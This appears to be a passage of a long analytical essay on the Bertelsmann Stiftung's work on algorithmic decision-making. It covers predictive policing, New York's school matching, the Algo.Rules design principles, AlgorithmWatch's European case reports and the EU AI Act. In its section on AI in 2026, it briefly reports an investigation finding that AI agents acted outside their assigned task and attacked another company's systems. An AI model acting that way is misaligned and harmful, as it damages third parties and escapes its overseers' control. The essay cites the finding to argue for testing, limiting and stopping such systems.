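The book is more convincing about the danger. Police find most crime where they look hardest, and the program then sends them back there. Suppose two districts each have 100 minor drug offences, and each patrol discovers ten. If three patrols work in one district and one in the other, the police record 30 offences and 10. If the program assigns patrols in proportion to these records, it will again send three quarters of them to the first district. This can happen every year without anyone noticing that the two districts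 have the same number of offences. The risk is lower for burglary, because victims usually report it.

Mayor Bill de Blasio's June 2017 plan to close the prison on Rikers Island also used algorithms. He wanted to reduce the number of prisoners in the city from fewer than 10,000 to 7,000 within five years and eventually to 5,000. Risk scores would help judges decide who had to await trial in prison and who could leave early. Researchers had calculated that the city could hold 42 percent fewer prisoners without an increase in crime if it released those with a low risk of reoffending. In an experiment in Virginia, courts that used software ordered pretrial detention half as often as courts that didn't, and their defendants were no more likely to miss trial or reoffend.

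The Virginia result is the stronger one because it comes from real decisions. The 42 percent figure depends on an estimate of what people in prison would have done if free, which nobody can observe. The Virginia trial could still mislead if the courts that used the software were already more lenient or had easier cases. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt set these gains for society against the harm to individuals such as Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin COMPAS case. Like Lischka and Klingel, they warn that prison itself can make another offence more likely. They attribute this to prisoners losing work, family and friends.

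In 2009, New York investigated 48,000 cases of suspected welfare fraud by hand and recovered 29 million dollars, or about 600 dollars per case. In 2014, with an algorithm, it recovered 46.5 million dollars from 30,000 cases, or 1,550 dollars per case. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt conclude that the number of false suspicions also fell. This is likely, since investigations fell by more than a third, but the figures do not prove it. If 50 percent of the people investigated were innocent in 2009 and 80 percent in 2014, there would have been 24,000 false suspicions in both years, and a few large frauds could still account for the additional money. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt object that people under investigation learn little about why the program selected them.

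### How the school-place procedure works

New York's assignment of high-school places is the book's best evidence for a useful public algorithm. Around 80,000 children apply every year, and each can list twelve of more than 400 schools. Until 2003, officials assigned places by hand, and some children received several offers while others received none. The Nobel laureate economist Alvin Roth designed a procedure that compares pupils' wishes with schools' capacities and selection criteria over several virtual rounds.

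In a small example, three schools have one place each.

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | East |
| Ben | North | East | South |
| Cem | South | North | East |

North would take Ben before Ana and Ana before Cem. South would take Ana before Cem and Cem before Ben. East accepts anyone.

1. Ana and Ben apply to North, and Cem applies to South. North keeps Ben and rejects Ana. South keeps Cem for now.
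2. Ana applies to South, which prefers her and rejects Cem.
3. Cem applies to North, which keeps Ben.
4. Cem applies to East and gets the place. Nobody is left without a school, so all the offers become final.

It matters that schools accept pupils only provisionally until the end. If South had given Cem its place for good in the first round, Ana would have lost it because she had tried for North first. Parents would then have a reason to hide their child's real first choice and list a safer school. Under the provisional procedure, Ana can list North first without that risk. No pupil in the example prefers another school that would also prefer them to a pupil it accepted.

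Before the reform, 41 percent of pupils got none of the four schools they could list. Afterwards, 96 percent got a school on their list, but the list had grown from four schools to twelve. In the example, if pupils could list only two schools, Cem would end up without a chosen school and the success rate would be 67 percent. With three choices, the same procedure gives a success rate of 100 percent.

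The authors write that the longer list does not explain the whole improvement, and their other figures support this. Half of the pupils now get their first choice and another third get their second, so about 83 percent get one of their top two, whereas only 59 percent got any of their four choices before the reform. Some of the difference could still come from new schools or from families choosing more realistically. In his lecture, Müller-Eiselt contrasted the 41 and 96 percent without mentioning the longer list, which makes the algorithm look better than the evidence supports.

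The procedure cannot create more places at good schools, and it leaves in place the inequality between neighbourhoods that Krüger and Lischka had described. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt add that wealthier families can pay advisers to help them with the list.

### What became of New York's transparency law

The hero of the opening chapter is James Vacca, a Democrat from the Bronx who chaired the city council's technology committee. In the 1980s, as a district manager, he had asked for more police officers. The authorities told him the crime rate was too low but would not give him the formula behind the decision. In August 2017 he introduced a bill requiring all city agencies to publish the source code of their algorithms. Experts objected that this would endanger security, help fraudsters and reveal trade secrets. The law the council passed on 11 December 2017 therefore only set up a commission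 to propose rules by the end of 2019.

The commission published its report in November 2019. The city had never given it a full list of the systems in use, and it could only make recommendations. De Blasio responded by creating a post for an algorithms official. Since 2022, another law has required city agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. This gave New Yorkers a useful public list, but that is much less than a right to know how, and by which criteria, the city uses algorithms to govern them.

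In the German edition, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt had written that New Yorkers could soon have such a right. In the English edition, published four months after the commission's report, they wrote that New Yorkers perhaps already had it. They also still wrote that the commission's rules were due by the end of 2019 and that the trend towards openness seemed unstoppable. In fact, the commission, like Vacca in the 1980s, faced an administration that withheld information. A public debate about goals requires a legal power to find out which systems exist.

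### Debate, control, variety and competence

The proposals in the book's last four chapters closely follow the four fields in which Krüger and Lischka had collected ideas a year earlier. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt want society to discuss where it uses algorithms, for what purpose and under which rules, but only for systems that seriously affect people's lives. In his lecture, Müller-Eiselt suggested public consultations and the package inserts that Zweig had proposed.

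For control, the authors require that people can recognise an algorithmic decision and that users or independent third parties can check, understand and contest it. They reject a standard technical inspection of every algorithm, and they also see no need for a separate law on algorithms. Legislators should add to existing laws and strengthen established authorities, such as those that supervise banks and medicines. Müller-Eiselt compared the possible checks with familiar ones:

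- before use, as with new medicines, vehicles and building permits
- during use, as with food inspections and company audits
- after something has gone wrong, as with air accident investigations

How strict the checks are would depend on a system's reach, its market, its effect on participation and the harm it could do.

This is sensible where a competent authority already exists. A bank supervisor understands lending and can learn to examine a credit program. Software that selects job applicants has no obvious supervisor, although the authors count recruitment among the uses with the most serious consequences. The European Union later adopted a separate law after all, the EU AI Act.

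Their third demand is variety. They want to prevent monopolies by giving competitors better access to high-quality data, and Müller-Eiselt added rules for public purchasing, money for projects that serve the common good, and more diverse development teams. Wider access to data could conflict with the control over personal data that the two had demanded in 2015. It also doesn't guarantee different results, since ten companies that train their programs on the same distorted data may all reject the same applicants.

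Finally, citizens should be able to judge whether an algorithm's decision matters to them, and people who commission or write software should consider its social consequences. A state agency would quickly build expertise throughout the public administration. Müller-Eiselt also wanted the subject in school curricula and a code of professional ethics that would apply to others besides programmers.

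The 2019 book presents Europe's late start as an opportunity to avoid other countries' mistakes. It calls for Europe to give the common good more weight than the United States does and to preserve more individual freedom than China does. But starting late also leaves Europeans with less say over the goals of systems they buy from American or Chinese companies.

### Dräger's objection to the term "artificial intelligence"

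On 5 April 2019 Dräger published an article in the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* whose title said that Germany was having the wrong debate about AI. According to the summary on *Media*, he thought the term "AI" was easily misunderstood because people acted as if humans and machines were enemies.

The foundation's website reframetech has a longer version of this case. The term "artificial intelligence" suggests that a machine could replace human intelligence as an artificial hip replaces a natural one. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt preferred "augmented intelligence", meaning machines that work only on behalf of people and extend some of their abilities. They said that in radiology, for example, computers are better than doctors at detecting tumours, but that errors are rarest when doctor and program work together.

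This describes well how many people would like to use AI, but a new name does not ensure that it is used that way. A doctor who overrules the program improves the result if the program is wrong but worsens it if the program is right. An employer may also prefer to replace a worker whom the software could have assisted. The examples on the website are also more optimistic than the book. They include recruitment programs that make suggestions without prejudice or discrimination, although Müller-Eiselt had warned in his lecture that such programs can exclude some applicants completely.

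### The book's view of AI in 2026

Dräger and Müller-Eiselt wrote only about narrow AI, which can pursue a limited number of goals set by people. They pointed out that a chess computer like Deep Blue would have no chance on a nine-by-nine board and could not tell a cat from a mouse. They considered AI that could do any cognitive task at least as well as a human to be science fiction for the time being, and wrote that nobody could seriously predict whether a superintelligence would ever exist. This was a reasonable and suitably cautious description of AI in 2019.

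By December 2026 the book's division of AI into two categories is out of date. A single general-purpose model can write software, solve open problems in mathematics and work through long tasks as an agent, planning and carrying out many steps by itself. Such a model may still be worse than people at some tasks, so it may not meet the book's definition of strong AI. But it is not limited to a few goals either, so it fits neither category.

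This weakens the proposal for a public debate about goals. A city can discuss what its program for assigning school places should achieve because the program does only one thing, but it cannot do the same for a model that helps one person with homework and another with a cyberattack. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that AI systems are so general that rules can hardly specify all their possible uses and harms. He proposed "behavioral red lines" instead. Society would then have to agree on what no system may do, which is probably easier than agreeing on what every system is for.

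The book also argues that the danger lies less in the superior power of machines than in their inadequacy. Its examples are nonsensical translations and self-driving cars that cause accidents a human driver might have avoided. Such errors still do harm, but a program that is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems is dangerous because it works, and correcting its mistakes would make it more dangerous.

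The claim that algorithms pursue the goals people set for them was too simple even for the book's own cases. New York's police wanted less crime, but their program worked with recorded crime, and the difference between the two produced the feedback loop. Modern agents can depart much further from their instructions. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* how AI agents had acted outside their assigned task and attacked another company's systems.

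The authors were right to hold people responsible for the results, because people still decide to train such agents and use them. But they wrongly inferred that whoever sets the goal controls the system. Even if a parliament chose an excellent goal after a long public debate, someone would have to test whether the system pursued it, limit what the system could access in the meantime, and be able to stop it.

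## Design rules, European reports and what followed, 2019 to 2026

*Algo.Rules* is a seven-page catalogue of nine rules for designing algorithmic systems. The Bertelsmann Stiftung drew it up with iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank, and released it on 7 March 2019. The rules are for the people who commission, build and run the software, while Dräger and Müller-Eiselt's book of the same year was mainly about what politicians and the public should do.

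The work began with a workshop in May 2018 and two preparatory studies. *Ethics for Algorithmists* examined what makes a professional code effective, using examples such as the Hippocratic Oath. *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (Rohde 2018) examined the strengths and weaknesses of existing catalogues. The two organisations then consulted 40 experts over the summer and invited the public to comment online at the end of the year. About 400 people had taken part by the launch, and the project's website, *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, later put the number at almost 500. Neither figure measures how much participants' comments changed the text.

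The rules cover only systems that significantly affect people's lives or society, such as software that filters job applications or advises courts. They apply whether the software learns from data or follows fixed instructions.

### The nine rules in a daycare office

Daycare places are scarce in Germany, and parents often apply to many facilities separately. The Bertelsmann Stiftung describes a couple who kept a booklet on 31 facilities. Some wanted to hear from the parents every four weeks, others every two months. The district of Steinfurt in North Rhine-Westphalia uses KitaMatch, open-source software that researchers at the economic institute ZEW developed in 2017. The district first settles on a common list of selection criteria, then parents name the facilities they prefer. The software compares the criteria and preferences and helps each facility see which families to offer a place.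 On a "matching day", this process fills all the free places within a few hours.

The table applies each rule to such a system.

| Rule | What it requires | What a daycare office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen competency | Those who build, run or choose the system understand it and its effects | Train facility managers, and show programmers how families look for a place |
| Define responsibilities | A person or organisation answers for the effects, never the software | Name the office that answers for a wrong rejection |
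| Document goals and anticipated impact | Written goals, data and expected effects before use | Record the criteria and who will probably gain or lose |
| Guarantee security | Tests before and during use, and protection against manipulation | Try the matching on invented families first |
| Provide labeling | People can tell that an algorithm is involved | Say so on the application form and in the reply |
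| Ensure intelligibility | Plain information about data and method, and a simpler system if it works about as well | Publish the criteria in the languages parents read |
| Safeguard manageability | People can oversee and change the system, or else nobody should use it | Let managers make exceptions and write down why |
| Monitor impact | Regular reviews, with access for outside auditors | Check every year which groups go without a place |
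| Establish complaint mechanisms | An explanation and an easy way to complain | Tell a rejected family which criterion decided, and review the case if they ask |

KitaMatch already allows managers to depart from its result "for special reasons". If a manager fills five of 20 places this way, a quarter of the places bypass the published criteria. An exception may protect a child in danger or help a friend's family, and an auditor could tell which only if the manager had recorded the reasons. The rules therefore work much better together than separately.

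The rules contain no moral norms, which the foundation considers an advantage because people in different cultures can then use them. Suppose one place is left for two children. Both of Mia's parents work full time, while Jonas needs help with German. If the criteria give ten points for working parents and five for language needs, Mia gets the place. If the points are reversed, Jonas gets it. The town could follow all nine rules in both cases. The rules make the choice visible, but the town council still has to decide how many points each criterion gets.

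The foundation expected the software to save time, make allocation fairer and give parents less reason to hide their real preferences. It based this on talks with experts and the first towns' experience, but gave no figures comparing results before and after the software was introduced. It also pointed out that no algorithm creates childcare places, and Germany needed 300,000 to 380,000 more for children under three by 2025.

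### Guides for developers and officials

The foundation had found that many earlier catalogues failed because their authors neglected how people would apply them, so it added guides. Its *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules*, for developers and their managers, starts with an impact test. A team estimates how much harm the system could do and how dependent people are on it. To judge dependence, the team considers whether a human checks the result, whether people can avoid the system without a disadvantage, and whether anyone can reverse the decision. The guide then lists questions on each rule.

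The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung* (2020) is the version for public authorities. It divides a project into planning, development and use, and describes eleven roles, from the head of an authority to the people affected. It recommends that planners first write down which results the system must avoid and which "red lines" it must not cross.

One of its three examples is a program that Austria's employment service developed to estimate a jobseeker's chance of finding work soon, using data such as gender, age, citizenship, health and caring duties. It placed people with high chances in group A, medium chances in group B and low chances in group C. Group B was to benefit most from support. The system could have affected about 1.2 million people a year. In August 2020, after much criticism, Austria's data protection authority prohibited its use, and the service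 contested the decision.

If mothers have found work more slowly in the past, such a program may put a mother in group C, where she would get less help, which could make the forecast come true. A planner who works through the checklist would probably notice this, but the guide doesn't prevent an authority from going ahead anyway.

### Can anyone measure AI ethics?

The main objection to all such principles is that nobody has the right to check whether companies follow them or the power to punish those that don't. A company can praise the nine rules on its website and ignore them in its products. The foundation largely accepted this objection. In *From principles to practice* (2020), its staff wrote that they, like many others, were struggling to get their principles used. They responded by working with VDE, a German engineering association that also sets standards, to make the principles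 measurable.

The resulting working paper, the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), argues that watchdogs cannot check a principle as vague as "transparency". Rules about a company's procedures have a different weakness. They invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large firms with big compliance departments. The group proposed to break each value down into criteria, indicators and observables, which gives the model its name, VCIO. For daycare software, the steps could look like this:

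1. Value: transparency.
2. Criterion: parents can understand why they did or did not get a place.
3. Indicator: does the reply explain the decision?
4. Observable: every reply does, only replies to complaints do, or none does.

The answers contribute to a label, similar to a refrigerator's energy label, with separate ratings for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. If a program protected data well but treated families unfairly, the separate ratings would show both, while a single seal of approval could obscure the unfairness.

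The label describes the product, so a second tool is needed to decide how good a rating must be for a particular use. This tool is a matrix with the possible harm on one axis and people's dependence on the decision on the other. Its five classes range from class 0, which needs no regulation, to class 4, in which nobody should use an algorithmic system. The European Commission was considering only two classes at the time, high-risk and everything else.

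The method makes disagreements more precise but does not remove them. Someone still has to decide whether an explanation given only after a complaint deserves a middling rating or a bad one. The group also left open whether the label would be voluntary or required by law. In 2020 the foundation acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the tools in practice. VDE has since turned the model into a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, and the OECD lists the framework in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Specialists evidently found it useful, but neither fact shows that a bad rating has led anyone to improve a product.

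### Looking for automated decisions in Europe

The foundation's first working paper had relied mostly on American cases. AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog organisation in Berlin, looked for European ones in *Automating Society* (2019), produced in cooperation with the foundation and with money from the Open Society Foundations. Researchers studied Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They recorded the public debate, proposed rules, supervisory bodies and systems already in use, and found more than 60 cases. *Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, 2020) presented over 100 cases from 16 countries, with more attention to the public sector.

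A company in Finland asked job applicants for the username and password of their private email account, scanned the messages and gave the employer a personality profile. The company said that practically nobody refused and that the applicants' consent made this legal, but a person who needs the job can hardly refuse freely. The data protection ombudsman had doubts but had not reached a decision when the 2019 edition went to press. AlgorithmWatch asked readers to imagine that research supported the profiles, an independent body had audited them and applicants could fill in a questionnaire instead. This would remove some objections, though an employer might still wonder what applicants who chose the questionnaire had to hide.

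Since 2016, a program in the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg has sorted applications for social benefits, checked them against the tax agency's database and issued decisions automatically, according to a talk announcement by the digital conference re:publica. This can be quick and consistent, but the database may not yet include a recent change in an applicant's situation.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to detect welfare fraud. AlgorithmWatch wanted to know whether SyRI's use of data was legal. It also wanted to know whether the government wanted the system because fraud was too complex to find in any other way, because there were too few caseworkers, or because politicians wanted to put pressure on the poor. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI because the law behind it violated the right to private life.

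The two partners differed on how often such a case arises. AlgorithmWatch considered whether to use a system at all a central question. The foundation wrote on its website reframetech in 2020 that this question mattered in only a few cases and that how authorities introduced the systems was decisive. The SyRI case supports AlgorithmWatch's view, since a clearer letter to the people under suspicion would not have given the government a right to combine their data. The foundation's view fits daycare allocation better, because somebody has to distribute the places anyway.

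### What the case collections can support

The 2019 edition's best argument was that the law has gaps. A program that forecasts burglaries by area may use no personal data, in which case data protection law does not apply. If the police then patrol one neighbourhood more and more, no individual has suffered discrimination, so anti-discrimination law does not help either. AlgorithmWatch therefore wanted new ways to control such collective effects. It also asked for more expertise in public administration, supervisors who could examine modern software, money for civil society and a place for civil liberties groups in official consultations. Its model for educating citizens was a free Finnish online course on AI in which almost 100,000 Finns had enrolled.

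A binding law does not solve the problem of enforcement. French authorities had been legally required since 2016 to make their algorithms transparent. Statewatch's *New report examines widespread deployment of automated decision making systems* recounts from the 2019 edition that journalists looked at three ministries and found that none had complied. In the 2020 edition, AlgorithmWatch reported that journalists, academics and civil society groups had stopped a growing number of harmful systems. Sarah Fischer of the foundation saw many good intentions but poor results, and called for common European rules on transparency, oversight and enforcement.

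These collections show that such systems exist in Europe, but not how common they are or how often they do harm. The researchers for the first edition had about five days each. They could not file freedom of information requests or pursue an authority that refused to answer, and in doubtful cases they usually included a system. They also left out applications from companies outside the EU, although American firms dominated many sectors. Systems that journalists had already exposed were easier to find than those that had received little public attention, whether those worked well or badly.

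The second edition described a rapid change from rare experiments to widespread use. The number of cases cannot confirm this, because the average rose only from five per country in the first edition (60 cases in 12 countries) to about six in the second (100 cases in 16 countries). More than 40 people worked on the second edition (Chiusi, 2020, *Life in the automated society*), and a better search could explain the whole difference.

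AlgorithmWatch recommended confining the debate to current or imminent developments and called discussion of artificial general intelligence a distraction. This kept attention on people whom software was already harming, but it also made the proposals of little use for general-purpose models, for which the EU later had to add a chapter to its AI law.

### The foundation's work after Dräger

Dräger left the Bertelsmann Stiftung at the end of 2021, according to Transport Journal's *A new head for the Kühne Foundation*. In April 2022 he became executive director of the board of trustees of the Kühne Foundation, a Swiss foundation active in logistics, medicine and culture. He had been on that board since 2008, according to the Kühne Foundation. His former colleagues did the work described below.

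In September 2022 the foundation replaced Ethics of Algorithms with reframe[Tech]. Julia Gundlach and Lajla Fetic wrote in its paper *Technology must be aligned with the common good* (2022) that society needed "concrete and binding efforts" as well as a discussion of ethics, and warned against "ethics washing", the use of principles as decoration. Their first plans included a campaign for a German register of AI systems the state uses, a test for officials to assess their own skills, and psychological studies of why people trust software too much or too little. They also wanted to help welfare organisations use algorithms, because they thought companies were developing the technology almost entirely for profit.

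The foundation has since shifted its focus from individual decisions to the companies that own the technology. In its current project, *Digitalization and the Common Good*, it warns that a few global corporations dominate digital infrastructure and put democracy under pressure. The *Projektnachrichten* page lists studies on publicly supported AI, on a European alternative to foreign digital infrastructure called EuroStack, and on decentralised social media. The new focus follows from a weakness in the earlier work. Even a town that writes excellent criteria for a program has little control if it has to rent the program from a company that can change the terms.

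On 2 November 2026 the foundation published a survey, *Most Europeans support homegrown digital alternatives*. It found that 67 percent of people in the EU would rather use European AI tools, social media and cloud services if they worked about as well as the current ones. That condition removes the main reason for staying with an American service. The figure therefore shows goodwill towards European products, but a government cannot use it to estimate how many people would accept a worse one. The foundation also has a potential conflict of interest, because Bertelsmann's television business competes with American platforms for viewers and advertising, though this does not make the result wrong.

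Another project took up Dräger's wish for public debate. In August 2026 the foundation published a policy brief from its work with the OECD on 50 uses of AI in citizen participation in 22 countries. Governments and civil society groups use AI to analyse large numbers of comments, answer questions and moderate discussions, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz kann Bürgerbeteiligung stärken*. The foundation concluded that AI can make participation more accessible and effective, depending on how people use it. If 1,000 residents comment on a new road and a program sorts their comments into ten themes, the council can take account of everyone, but one resident's warning about an unstable slope may be lost under "other concerns".

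### Which demands became law

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many uses in recruitment, education, public benefits, policing and courts, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. In the table, "both dates" means that a duty begins in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for products.

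| The foundation's demand | What the Act contains | Start |
|---|---|---|
| No use at all where the risk is too high | Bans on some practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Competent staff | Trained people with real authority must oversee high-risk systems | Both dates |
| Clear responsibility | Separate duties for those who supply a system and those who use it | Both dates |
| Documented goals | Technical documentation, including the intended purpose | Both dates |
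| Impact assessment before use | Public bodies and some companies must assess effects on fundamental rights | December 2027 |
| Security | Robustness and protection against attacks | Both dates |
| Labelling of machines that imitate people | Chatbots must be recognisable as such | August 2026 |
| Labelling of automated decisions | People must learn that a high-risk system helped decide about them | December 2027 |
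| Intelligible decisions | A right to an explanation, but no duty to prefer a simpler system | In practice, December 2027 |
| Manageability | People must be able to intervene and stop the system | Both dates |
| Monitoring and independent audits | Suppliers must monitor their systems, but many may certify themselves | Both dates |
| Complaints | A right to complain to an authority, but no general duty for users of a system to run a complaints office | August 2026 |
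| A public register | An EU database of high-risk systems, with police and migration entries hidden from the public | In practice, December 2027 |
| A graded ethics label | Nothing comparable | None |

Most of the nine rules therefore have some counterpart in the Act, although usually a narrower one. The largest difference is in the software they cover. *Algo.Rules* includes programs that follow fixed instructions, and AlgorithmWatch had warned in 2019 that simple scoring systems could have a major effect on people's lives. The Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people, so KitaMatch probably falls outside it, even if a family depends heavily on the result. The Act also contains no duty to keep a variety of systems in use, which the 2019 book had called for.

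The postponement most affects people whom such systems already assess. An applicant rejected by a recruitment program in spring 2027 will have to rely mainly on data protection and anti-discrimination law, and AlgorithmWatch had found gaps in both. The foundation has published proposals for simplifying the Act without weakening its protection, so it evidently considers some of the burdens on companies unnecessary.

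The similarities do not show that the foundation influenced the Act. By 2020 there were well over a hundred sets of AI guidelines, and nearly all of them named values such as privacy, fairness and transparency. A law built on those values would resemble *Algo.Rules* even if nobody who drafted it had read them. The foundation and AlgorithmWatch did present their first report in the European Parliament on 29 January 2019, at the invitation of several members, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE, who helped lead the work on the ethics label, later chaired the European standards committee for AI, as his lecture slides, *Operationalising Trust* (2023), show. That committee drafts technical standards that companies can use to comply with the Act. His position gave him an opportunity to bring in ideas from the label, but it does not establish that any standard or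 clause of the law came from them.
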